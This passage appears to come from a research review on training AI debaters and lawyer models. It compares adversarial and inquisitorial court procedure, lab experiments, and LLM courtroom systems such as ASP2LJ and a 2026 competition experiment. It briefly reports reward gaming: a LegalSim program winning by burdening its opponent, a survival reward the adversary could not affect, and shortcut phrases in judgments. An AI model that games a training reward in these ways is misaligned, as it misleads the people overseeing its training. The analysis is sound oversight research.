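Scoring the debate by the report or by the hospital records rewards the same debater, but for different reasons. The report's headline figure comes from a past trial, mostly of younger people, so it would have favoured "yes" whatever happened the next winter. If the claim had set the target at 55 per cent, the report would still have supported it, but the hospital estimate would have counted against it.

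The records also don't prove that the panel reasoned badly. A specialist who put the chance of success at 40 per cent would have voted with the majority, and events with a 40 per cent chance often happen. Only the panel's track record over many such questions could show whether its doubts were justified.

Training on these keys would teach different habits. A debater scored against the report learns to find the headline result and quote it. One scored against the panel learns to anticipate what specialists find convincing, including any mistake they share. Scoring against the hospital records would reward good probabilities, but outcomes would arrive too slowly to supply most of the training signal. A designer could train on the panel's verdicts and use outcomes to audit the panel, at least for claims that predict something countable. Such an audit may be impossible for the shipowner's lost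 log, because no future event is guaranteed to show where the ship stopped.

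## Courts as a test of adversarial fact-finding

A court hearing the shipowner's case has to decide whether the ship stopped, even though the log is lost. It usually does so after hearing two sides that each want to win. Lawyers have argued for at least a century about whether this is a good way to find the truth. Real verdicts provide little evidence either way because, as Damaska (1975) explains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, it is very hard to establish what really happened and compare the verdicts with it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from economic models and laboratory experiments.

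### The judge as listener or investigator

In adversarial procedure, the main tradition in England and the United States, the parties find and present the evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) traces the distinction to the twelfth century, when only a private accuser could start an adversarial case but a court could open an inquisitorial case itself.

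Suppose a sailor says the ship entered a harbour on the way to Portsmouth. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge has already read a summary of what the sailor knows. The judge lets the sailor tell the story, then asks questions, and the parties fill in what is missing. In an adversarial trial, the merchant's lawyer interviews the sailor beforehand and asks narrow questions in court to bring out the parts that help the merchant. The shipowner's lawyer then cross-examines the sailor, while the judge or jury mostly listens.

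Damaska finds weaknesses in both methods. A judge who has read the file forms a theory early and may be more receptive to evidence that fits it, whereas a passive listener can wait longer before forming a view. But a lawyer's preparation can change what a witness remembers, and cross-examination can make a reliable witness look unreliable. If both sides would rather not mention a fact, the court may never hear it.

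Continental and common-law courts differ less in practice than in these descriptions. Parisi cites the observation that continental judges depend heavily on the parties for evidence, and that common-law judges may ask their own questions but rarely do.

### Why opponents might bring out the truth

Evidence that hurts one side usually helps the other. If both sides have all the evidence, whichever side a piece helps will want to reveal it, so the court will learn everything. Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, credits this argument to Milgrom and Roberts (1986). Botelho (2001) writes in *Strategic behavior at trial* that their result holds even if the court doesn't realise that the parties are being selective.

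Botelho also describes a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which the jury is biased as well as naive. The jury must estimate the true probability *p* that a coin lands heads. Both parties pay to toss the coin, but the plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails. The jury treats these reports as a random sample, and it starts as though it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After the parties report *h* heads and *t* tails, it estimates *p* as (*a* + *h*)/*N*, where *N* = *a* + *b* + *h* + *t*.

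A short calculation shows how the jury can still get the right answer. Let each toss cost *c*, so that a head costs *c*/*p* on average and a tail costs *c*/(1 − *p*). Let the plaintiff receive *S* times the jury's estimate from the defendant. Each party keeps tossing until another useful result would cost as much as it gains, which means

*S*(*b* + *t*)/*N*² = *c*/*p* and *S*(*a* + *h*)/*N*² = *c*/(1 − *p*).

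Dividing the second equation by the first gives (*a* + *h*)/(*b* + *t*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate is exactly *p*. The party the jury favours at the start needs less evidence and stops sooner, which cancels the jury's initial bias as long as both parties still find it worth presenting some evidence.

This works only if tosses cost both parties the same. If the plaintiff pays half as much per toss, the odds double, and the jury concludes that a fair coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) similarly found that differences in search costs can bias the outcome even when the court treats both sides' evidence without bias.

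Competition also doesn't remove every kind of bias. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino, in 2000, replaced a jury bias that adds to the evidence with one that multiplies it, and found that opposition could make the bias worse. In the simplest case, a jury with no initial opinion counts every head as two, and the same calculation then doubles the odds, however much evidence the parties produce. Opponents can thus outweigh a judge's first impression but not a lasting tendency to overvalue one kind of argument, such as some language-model judges' preference for long answers.

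### Learning from silence

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares hearing from two opposed parties with relying on an investigator who is, on average, as well informed as they are. The court makes better decisions with the opposed parties because it can choose which of them bears the burden of proof, and so loses if neither side can prove its case.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the ship is equally likely to have stopped or not. The shipowner can prove what happened 90 per cent of the time and the merchant 30 per cent, but each does so only when the truth helps their own case. The investigator can prove it 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two, and guesses the rest of the time.

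| Procedure | Errors if the ship stopped | Errors if it did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Opposed parties, burden on the shipowner | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Opposed parties, burden on the merchant | 70% | 0% | 35% |

A shipowner who sailed directly could usually have proved it, so the shipowner's silence is good evidence that the ship stopped. The merchant's silence is weak evidence. If each party could prove the truth 60 per cent of the time, the error rate would be 20 per cent whichever party bore the burden of proof, the same as the investigator's. The adversarial procedure's advantage in this example therefore comes from one party knowing more than the other. Shin's 1996 working paper attributes the procedure's superiority to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last.

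But the court has to know which party is better informed, because putting the burden of proof on the wrong one is much worse than using the investigator. Chowdhury and colleagues set a burden of proof by counting "inconclusive" verdicts on climate claims as "supported", but they did not base it on which side could more easily have found the evidence.

Silence is weaker evidence if a party may have searched and found nothing. Kim considers a plaintiff who has consulted an expert and then says nothing. Let μ be the court's initial probability that the defendant is right, *e* the chance that the expert finds evidence, and *p* now the chance that such evidence points the right way. The plaintiff speaks only if the expert finds helpful evidence, which happens with probability *ep* if the plaintiff is right and *e*(1 − *p*) if the defendant is. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the defendant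 is right, μ/(1 − μ), by

(1 − *e*(1 − *p*)) / (1 − *ep*).

With μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9, the odds rise from 1 to about 3.3, and the probability from 50 to 77 per cent. If both parties have consulted equally good experts and both say nothing, their silences cancel out and the court's estimate does not change. The same happens if each presents a favourable expert.

### Paying advocates to search

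In these models a party searches for evidence because it wants to win. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether a decision-maker who must pay for information should hire one neutral investigator or two advocates. Suppose pay can depend only on the final decision. If an investigator finds equally strong evidence for both sides, the evidence cancels out, and the decision and the pay are the same as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has a reason not to look for evidence for the other.

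For example, suppose each search costs 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of finding evidence, which nobody can hide. An investigator who earns a reward only when the evidence favours one side has a 30 per cent chance of earning it after searching for one side. Searching for both raises this to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the reward is at least 1/0.12, or about 8.33. At that reward, the expected payment is 3.5, while the two searches cost 2.

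Suppose each side now has its own advocate, who earns a reward only if that side wins. If both advocates search, each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An advocate who doesn't search cannot win, so a reward of about 4.76 is enough to motivate a search. The expected payments to the two advocates then total 2, which equals the cost of their searches.

Advocates can hide what they find. Kim compares experts hired by the parties with experts appointed by the court and finds a trade-off. Because a party cares only about winning, it may pay for expert advice that a court would not think worth the cost. But with the same amount of advice, a court decides more accurately when it appoints the experts itself, since the parties present only the advice that helps them.

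*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure can always provide a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The paper adds that inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas adversarial investigations depend mainly on what each party can afford.

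### The best evidence or the average

Even if both sides search well, the court may see an unrepresentative selection of the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court as comparing the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court as taking the average of a sample.

Suppose there are five pieces of evidence about the ship. Positive numbers support the merchant, negative numbers support the shipowner, and numbers farther from zero mean stronger evidence. The last column of the table shows half the difference between the strengths of the two best pieces, to put both methods on the same scale.

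| Evidence | Average | Merchant's best | Shipowner's best | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −3, −3, −2, −1, 5 | −0.8 | 5 | 3 | +1 |

In the first row, the evidence is symmetric and both methods score the case as even. In the second row, the evidence is skewed, with four pieces supporting the shipowner but the single strongest piece supporting the merchant, and the methods give opposite verdicts. Daughety and Reinganum also identify this kind of asymmetry as a source of bias.

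The average is better only if the investigator finds a representative sample. In the symmetric case, an investigator who found only −4, −1 and 0 would get an average of about −1.7 and wrongly favour the shipowner. Parties who knew where to look would find −4 and 4 and show that the case was even. Kobayashi and Froeb find that adversarial procedure has the advantage of better information, that inquisitorial procedure has the advantage of neutrality, and that neither is always superior.

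The parties can also exaggerate when everyone has the same evidence, by offering different explanations of it. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) study a court that has to choose between two such explanations. If the court always recognises which one fits the evidence better, both sides offer the best explanation, since any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more plausible rival. If the court makes mistakes, the plaintiff wins with probability

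*L*_P^λ / (*L*_P^λ + *L*_D^λ),

where *L*_P and *L*_D measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's explanations fit, and λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. A plaintiff whose explanation fits half as well as the defendant's wins a third of the time when λ = 1 but only 3 per cent of the time when λ = 5.

Parties gain more from exaggerating when the court is less discerning. When the evidence makes exaggeration easier in one direction than the other, decisions are biased towards the side with the less likely and more extreme explanation. The bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the amount of evidence grows. For training, this suggests that a judge's errors both let some bad arguments win and encourage the players to make more of them.

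### Trials in the laboratory

Experimenters can control the facts of a case by writing it themselves. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) used this method to test the claim that partisan lawyers search harder. In the study, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a stabbing in a tavern. The students bought facts with points they had an incentive to save, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to show the judge.

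Half of the students worked for a client and could earn more if the client won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Lind and colleagues also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

The partisans searched harder only when the facts were against them. When 25 per cent of the facts favoured them, they bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for the students helping the judge. At 50 or 75 per cent, the difference was not statistically significant. The partisans also showed the judge almost none of the facts that hurt their clients.

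Lind and colleagues matched the students in pairs to see what would reach the judge. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of facts that favoured the side named in the first column.

| Pair of lawyers | Facts found 50–50 | Facts found 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both help the judge (either side) | 50–50 | 25–75 |
| One partisan (the partisan's side) | 60–40 | 33–67 |
| Two opposed partisans (the weaker side) | 50–50 | 36–64 |

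Opposed partisans made an uneven case look closer than it was, because the one on the weaker side had found more to say. All the pairs presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them, so opposed partisans did not give the judge more information overall.

Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this distortion. If the facts found so far happen to be unrepresentative, extra effort by the weaker side helps to correct them, but if they are representative, it hides the strength of the better case. The experiment can't show which effect matters more in practice, because it measured what the lawyers presented and not whether verdicts were correct.

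A later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000) by Block, Parker and colleagues, did measure accuracy. A referee decided between one party who deserved to win and another who deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the inquiry and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee also controlled the inquiry.

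Inquisitorial procedure brought out the damaging fact more often, and led to more accurate decisions, when only the party who deserved to lose knew it. Adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue about the fact, probably because an opponent needs to know where to look. In the debates about hidden stories, both debaters had read the whole text, so those debates resembled the case where adversarial procedure did better. A critic who knows only what the answerer chooses to reveal would be closer to the case where it did worse.

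*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) looks at the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory relies on the court to interpret silence in these cases, but the people deciding did not reason as the theory assumes. In a 2004 version of the analysis, inquisitorial decisions were more accurate, and adversarial decision-makers were more inclined to divide the money equally. Used as a training signal, an equal split would reward a false claim as much as a true one.

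### Questions of fact and questions of law

Some experiments on trials have no correct verdict. Damaska discusses one from 1972, in which Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave students 25 facts for and 25 against a defendant who claimed self-defence. The researchers had led half the students to expect that he was guilty. These students convicted less often when two people presented the opposing facts than when one person presented them all.

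This suggests that opposition can counteract a judge's bias, but Damaska objects that the result provides little evidence about accuracy. The students had no reason to doubt the facts they heard, so they were mainly deciding whether the defendant had used more force than the law allows, not weighing evidence. The experimenters had no independent answer to that question, so the students who followed their bias may have been right.

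Damaska illustrates the difference between fact and legal evaluation with a charge of causing death by reckless driving. How fast the car was going is a fact about the outside world. What the driver knew is also a fact, although the court has to infer it. Whether the driver fell short of the required standard of care is a legal evaluation, which Damaska would call correct or incorrect only within a particular legal framework. Questions of fact and law are hard to separate in practice, because a court has to know which rule applies before it can tell which facts matter. For instance, whether a ship stopped on the way matters only if the contract required direct sailing.

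Philosophers disagree about whether legal evaluations always have a right answer. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have clear cases and borderline ones. A lorry is clearly a vehicle, but the towed chicken coop is borderline. Hart thought that when existing law does not settle such a case, the judge has to use discretion and in effect makes new law.

Dworkin rejected this view. Judges and lawyers argue about hard cases as if they were trying to discover what the law already requires. If the judge were making new law, the loser would be liable under a rule that did not exist when they acted. Dworkin thought the right answer followed from the best overall justification of the existing law, including its moral principles. Defenders of Hart can reply that this justification may not settle every case, because two principles can conflict without either clearly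 outweighing the other. Endicott's argument from vagueness leads to a similar conclusion.

The dispute affects what a legal score could mean, but neither position provides correct answers to score against. Even if Dworkin is right, competent judges can disagree about the best justification, and no procedure outside legal argument can show which judge has found it. An appeal ruling is more authoritative, but the appeal judges can also be mistaken. If Hart is right, two opposite rulings in a borderline case may both be legally permissible, and a score that rewards only one of them trains a model to follow the court's preference.

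Some parts of a legal argument can still be plainly wrong. Anyone can check whether a lawyer has misquoted a statute or cited a case that does not exist. An argument must pass these checks to be right, but passing them does not settle how to read a disputed clause.

### Exonerations

Courts sometimes learn much later that they convicted the wrong person, for example when a DNA test rules out the defendant. These exonerations are among the few cases where a verdict can be checked against something close to ground truth. They can prove that particular convictions were mistaken and help explain why, but they are a poor measure of how often courts make mistakes.

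Suppose two court systems each convict 1,000 people. The first wrongly convicts 50, and usable DNA survives in a tenth of those cases. The second wrongly convicts 20, and usable DNA survives in half. If DNA testing reveals every wrongful conviction where usable DNA survives, the first system will have 5 exonerations and the second will have 10. The first system looks better even though it makes more errors, because fewer of them are discovered. Wrongful acquittals are even harder to count, since people rarely keep investigating after an acquittal.

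In *Lessons from Inquisitorialism*, Slobogin (2014) argues that the American adversarial system is a significant cause of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The article recommends more judicial control, less adversarial treatment of experts and a requirement that defendants testify, though not under oath. These proposals fit the models, in which neutral experts make it harder to hide evidence. But exonerations alone could not show that opposed advocacy is to blame, because most American convictions follow a guilty plea, without a trial at which both sides present evidence.

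An audit of a training signal can avoid this problem if the designers choose which questions to check at random, before they see the judge's verdicts. If they wait for mistakes to emerge, they will mostly learn about the kinds that are easy to discover.

### The value of a fair procedure

Apart from accuracy, people also defend adversarial trials because they think a defendant is entitled to answer the accusations and challenge the evidence, even if doing so would not change the verdict. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes procedures that aim at an independently correct result from those, like a fair bet, whose result is fair because the rules were followed. It uses the criminal trial as an example of the first kind, since a trial aims to convict only the guilty but cannot guarantee this.

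A fair procedure therefore cannot entirely replace accuracy. *Accuracy in Adjudication* points out that a coin toss would settle every case quickly and clearly, but people would soon lose confidence in the courts. Because a coin toss would also treat both sides equally, this loss of confidence suggests that people expect a fair trial to respond to the evidence.

Courts may also accept more mistakes in total to avoid the worst ones. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. One procedure convicts 78 of them and 4 innocent people, while another convicts 65 of them and 1 innocent person. The first makes 6 errors and the second 16, but many people would prefer the second because it sends fewer innocent people to prison. Damaska therefore treats reducing false convictions and reducing the total number of errors as separate aims.

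These reasons for using opposed advocates in court are not reasons to expect a better training signal, because a critic is useful in training only if its arguments help to rank the answers correctly. Public confidence is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system provides depended strongly on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not.

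## Language models trained as opposing lawyers

In the economic models of advocacy, opposing lawyers help by finding evidence that a court would otherwise miss. When language models play the lawyers, both usually start from the same written case, so they compete mainly over which laws apply and what the facts mean. Researchers have built several such systems, mostly for Chinese law, but some of them don't train the lawyers. A 2026 experiment designed to isolate the effect of competition found no reliable benefit.

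### How ASP2LJ trains its lawyers

*ASP2LJ* (2025) describes a system whose lawyers are copies of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a model with seven billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives several randomly chosen articles of Chinese law and writes a case. The case includes the facts, the plaintiff's claim and the defendant's reply, but no verdict.
2. Two lawyers argue the case for three rounds. They look up laws and earlier cases, state their positions and answer each other.
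3. GPT-4o scores each speech from 0 to 5 on its citations, its coherence and the depth of its analysis, and suggests improvements. The lawyer revises the speech, and the cycle repeats three times.
4. Training makes the lawyer model more likely to write the highest-scoring arguments and less likely to write the lowest-scoring ones.
5. The trained lawyers argue real cases. A judge model reads their arguments, looks up laws and similar cases, and predicts the verdict.

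The lawyers are not rewarded for winning, although the paper calls this adversarial self-play. The opponent provides arguments to answer, but the reward comes from GPT-4o's rating of each speech. Both lawyers can score 15 out of 15 in the same debate, and the judge's verdict does not affect their training.

Rewarding wins would have its own problems, since lawyers can win for reasons unrelated to the merits. In a simulation from *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), a program rewarded partly for increasing its opponent's burden won 74 per cent of its cases, counting each settlement as half a win.

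The table gives results for first-instance cases from SimuCourt, a collection of 420 Chinese cases. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

| Prediction | Qwen alone | GPT-4 | ASP2LJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant laws (F1) | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Civil and administrative outcomes (F1) | 0.293 | 0.476 | 0.401 |
| Criminal charge (accuracy) | 86.2% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
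| Prison term (accuracy) | 25.0% | 53.1% | 38.4% |
| Fine (accuracy) | 27.5% | 35.5% | 46.3% |

Much of the improvement over Qwen may come from looking up laws and cases. In a separate test on 120 rare cases, the full system predicted the criminal charge correctly 85.0 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 77.9 per cent without the search tools, 79.8 without the lawyers' arguments and 82.3 with untrained lawyers. The 2.7 points gained by training the lawyers amount to less than one case, because only 30 of the 120 cases were criminal. The other measures also improved slightly with trained lawyers, so there may be a small benefit. But the paper does not compare the system with lawyers trained on GPT-4o's scores without an opponent, so it is unclear whether the opposition caused that benefit.

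### Lawyers that keep notes or follow instructions

*AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) had two GPT-4o-mini lawyers argue 1,000 civil cases without changing the model's parameters. After each case, the lawyers added notes on laws, debating strategies and the case itself to a store that they could search later. On 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, GPT-4o-mini answered 65 correctly without the notes, 80 with them, and 72 when it could search the case database but had no notes from the debates. The eight-question difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. Practising lawyers also preferred the version with notes. Chen and colleagues did not test notes made by a single model studying the same cases alone.

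*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, which relies on instructions, searches and memory within a trial. Its agents act out the five stages of a Chinese criminal trial, and the judge then gives a sentence. On 200 real cases, the simulated trial raised accuracy in predicting whether the court had granted probation from 50.5 to 73.0 per cent. The share of prison terms in the correct statutory range rose only from 87 to 88 per cent.

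Three legal experts also compared simulated trials with transcripts of 20 real ones. Overall, they preferred the simulated prosecutor and defence lawyer in all 20 cases and the simulated judge in 19. Yet in one of these simulated trials, the prosecutor asked leading questions and the judge failed to check the evidence properly. Experts can evidently prefer a transcript overall even if it contains serious procedural faults.

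### An experiment on competition itself

These systems combine opposition with other possible sources of improvement, such as search tools, feedback and extra practice. In August 2026, Kim published an experiment designed to separate their effects. A model learned to write legal arguments from cases that came with attacks, weaknesses and possible defences. It earned rewards for citing correctly, covering the required legal elements and using the right format.

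One version of the training added an adversary and a "survival" reward. The adversary, a frozen copy of the model that Kim replaced from time to time with a newer one, attacked each argument. A program checked the citations on both sides, so neither could win by citing an invented authority. The control version had no adversary or survival reward but was otherwise identical and used a comparable amount of computation. Any benefit from the difficult cases should therefore appear in both versions.

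Kim compared the two versions in four ways, then ran a follow-up with a stronger adversary:

| Test | Result for the competitive version |
|---|---|
| Main measure on unseen cases | Small difference, not statistically significant |
| Two pairs of runs with different random seeds | F1 higher by 0.004 and 0.007, neither significant |
| Score retained after an attack, 29 cases | 0.051, compared with 0.058 for the control |
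| Blind comparison by an independent judge model | 28 wins, 29 losses, 9 ties |
| Follow-up with a stronger adversary, blind comparison | 32 wins, 32 losses, 2 ties |

The third test had at first shown an advantage of about 29 per cent for competition on 18 cases. Kim attributes the disappearance of this advantage to the small sample. But the two versions tied on 28 of the 29 cases, and the control did better on the other, so no subset of these results could show an advantage for competition. The cases, the arguments or the scoring must also have changed.

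Both versions' final scores on this test are also close to zero, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The whole gap comes from one case, where the control scored about 0.2 higher.

### What the null result leaves open

The blind comparison was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Excluding ties, the competitive version won 49 per cent of 57 comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 62 per cent. If competition had raised the true win rate to 60 per cent, a test of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a true rate of 55 per cent four times out of five would take nearly 800 comparisons. The experiment is evidence against a large benefit from this training method, but the results are consistent with a moderate benefit or harm.

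A more serious problem is that the survival reward barely measured survival. It depended on how many authorities from an answer key the model cited and on whether the adversary cited the same ones in its attack. For example, the key might list three cases that support the shipowner, and the model might cite two of them. A good opposing lawyer will cite different cases, which support the merchant, so the model keeps its credit for both citations however damaging the attack is.

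Kim discovered the problem by inspecting the adversary. An earlier adversary had cited some authorities from the key, but only because it kept failing to stay in its role. Kim therefore changed the final evaluation to a blind comparison, but doesn't describe repairing the training reward. If the attacks barely affected the reward, both versions were training towards almost the same goal, and we would expect similar results.

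The stronger adversary does not resolve this. Kim replaced the adversary with the latest copy of the model in every round, and the adversary's verified citations rose from 56 to 62. But more citations do not necessarily make an attack more damaging, and a better attack cannot teach the model much if it hardly changes the reward. Kim says the follow-up rules out the explanation that the adversary was too weak, but elsewhere acknowledges that it does not eliminate that possibility.

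The paper names neither the base model nor the dataset, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies. The result does not contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic improved training on mathematics, where the judge's votes responded to the critic's arguments. To settle the question for law, Kim recommends at least five random seeds, a main measure chosen in advance, a statistical power calculation and a second subject area. A repeat should also confirm before training that a damaging attack lowers the survival reward and a harmless one does not.

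### Verdicts, rubrics and exams as labels

Even a large and well-designed experiment needs labels for which arguments or judgments are better. Suppose Rosa hires a removal firm to move her piano, finds the soundboard cracked, and claims £900. The firm dropped the piano but says the crack was old. Rosa misses the hearing, so the court rules for the firm, and the case summary doesn't give the reason for the ruling.

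A lawyer model now argues both sides before a judge model. At first, the judge rules for Rosa half the time. The table uses invented numbers to show what training on each label could do.

| Label | What the lawyer model learns | Score before and after | Judge finds for Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded verdict | To stress that the crack could be old and leave out Rosa's witness | 50% → 80% agreement | 50% → 20% |
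| Rubric for arguments | To cite more laws and answer more points on both sides | 9 → 13 out of 15 | 50% → 50% |
| Bar-exam answers | That a firm must pay for damage it causes but not for earlier damage | 60% → 90% correct | 50% → 50% |

Training on the recorded verdict makes the judgment less accurate because the court ruled against Rosa for missing a hearing, which had nothing to do with the piano. Training on the rubric improves both sides equally but leaves the judge no closer to knowing who is right. Training on the exam teaches a correct rule, but both sides already accept it and disagree only about when the piano cracked. A higher score on any of these labels would not make the ruling against Rosa fairer.

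Optimising for agreement with recorded verdicts can also create a perverse incentive to strengthen only one side's advocacy. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to score how closely simulated judgments matched real ones in 30 cases. Instructing the plaintiff to argue more strongly raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while giving the defendant the same instruction lowered it to 4.91. They suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge identify the claims and remedies.

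Another difficulty is that researchers usually take the facts of a case from the published decision, which a judge wrote after deciding who should win. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. A language model picked out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A simple program that saw only these phrases scored 56.1 out of 100 on macro-F1, while doctoral students in employment law who read the case summaries scored about 51.

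A rubric can also reward an argument that has the right form without the right content. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one's answers to questions about Canadian law, many of which asked it to defend an assigned side. They measured how many words its answers shared with the larger model's, which they describe as a proxy for overlap, not legal correctness. Given the statute, the untrained model scored 0.20 and the trained one 0.65. Without the statute, the trained model still scored 0.52, but 83 per cent of its quotations had no basis in the law. A more detailed rubric could penalise false quotations, but someone would still have to judge the reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) concludes that language models alone cannot reliably grade legal reasoning or judgment writing.

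Exams have more objective answers, and scores on them predict some wider ability. In *LegalScope* (2026), the exam scores of 28 groups of models correlated at 0.82 with their scores on real Chinese cases, although the best models on the exams were not always the best on the cases.

The link seems weaker for human lawyers. The law school UC Law SF describes a study of 524 recently licensed lawyers in Nevada that compared their bar-exam scores with ratings from colleagues, supervisors, judges and the lawyers themselves. According to Nevada Lawyer (2023), the relationship between multiple-choice scores and effectiveness was "negligible, although positive". The study included only people who had qualified as lawyers, so it provides little evidence about people who fail the exam.

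### Predicting courts as a goal

A defender of recorded verdicts can reply that predicting how courts will rule is useful in itself. Suppose the removal firm offers Rosa £300 to settle, and going to court would cost her £150 whether she wins or loses. With a 40 per cent chance of winning £900, she can expect 0.4 × 900 − 150 = £210 from a trial and should accept the offer. With a 60 per cent chance, she can expect £390 and should refuse. She needs to know how the court is likely to rule, even if that ruling would be wrong.

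Predictions of rulings are also easier to check than legal correctness. Even in a borderline case where Hart would say the law gives no right answer, the court eventually rules, and the ruling shows whether the prediction was accurate. Rulings therefore provide a form of ground truth for training a model to predict them, but not for training it to say what they should have been.

The evidence suggests such prediction is possible. When Watson and colleagues removed the revealing phrases and retrained their program, its score fell only from 62.3 to 61.6. Some hints probably remained, because a law professor who reviewed a sample of phrases agreed with the language model's choices only 53 per cent of the time. A stricter test would use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell with such documents,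 though these can also omit evidence the court later heard.

Few studies pass a test of this kind. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. The paper suggests that a well-tested system could help explain which features of a legal brief lead to poor outcomes, but it opposes using such systems to decide cases or recommend final decisions. If courts began to follow the predictions, their rulings would no longer be an independent check on the predictions' accuracy.
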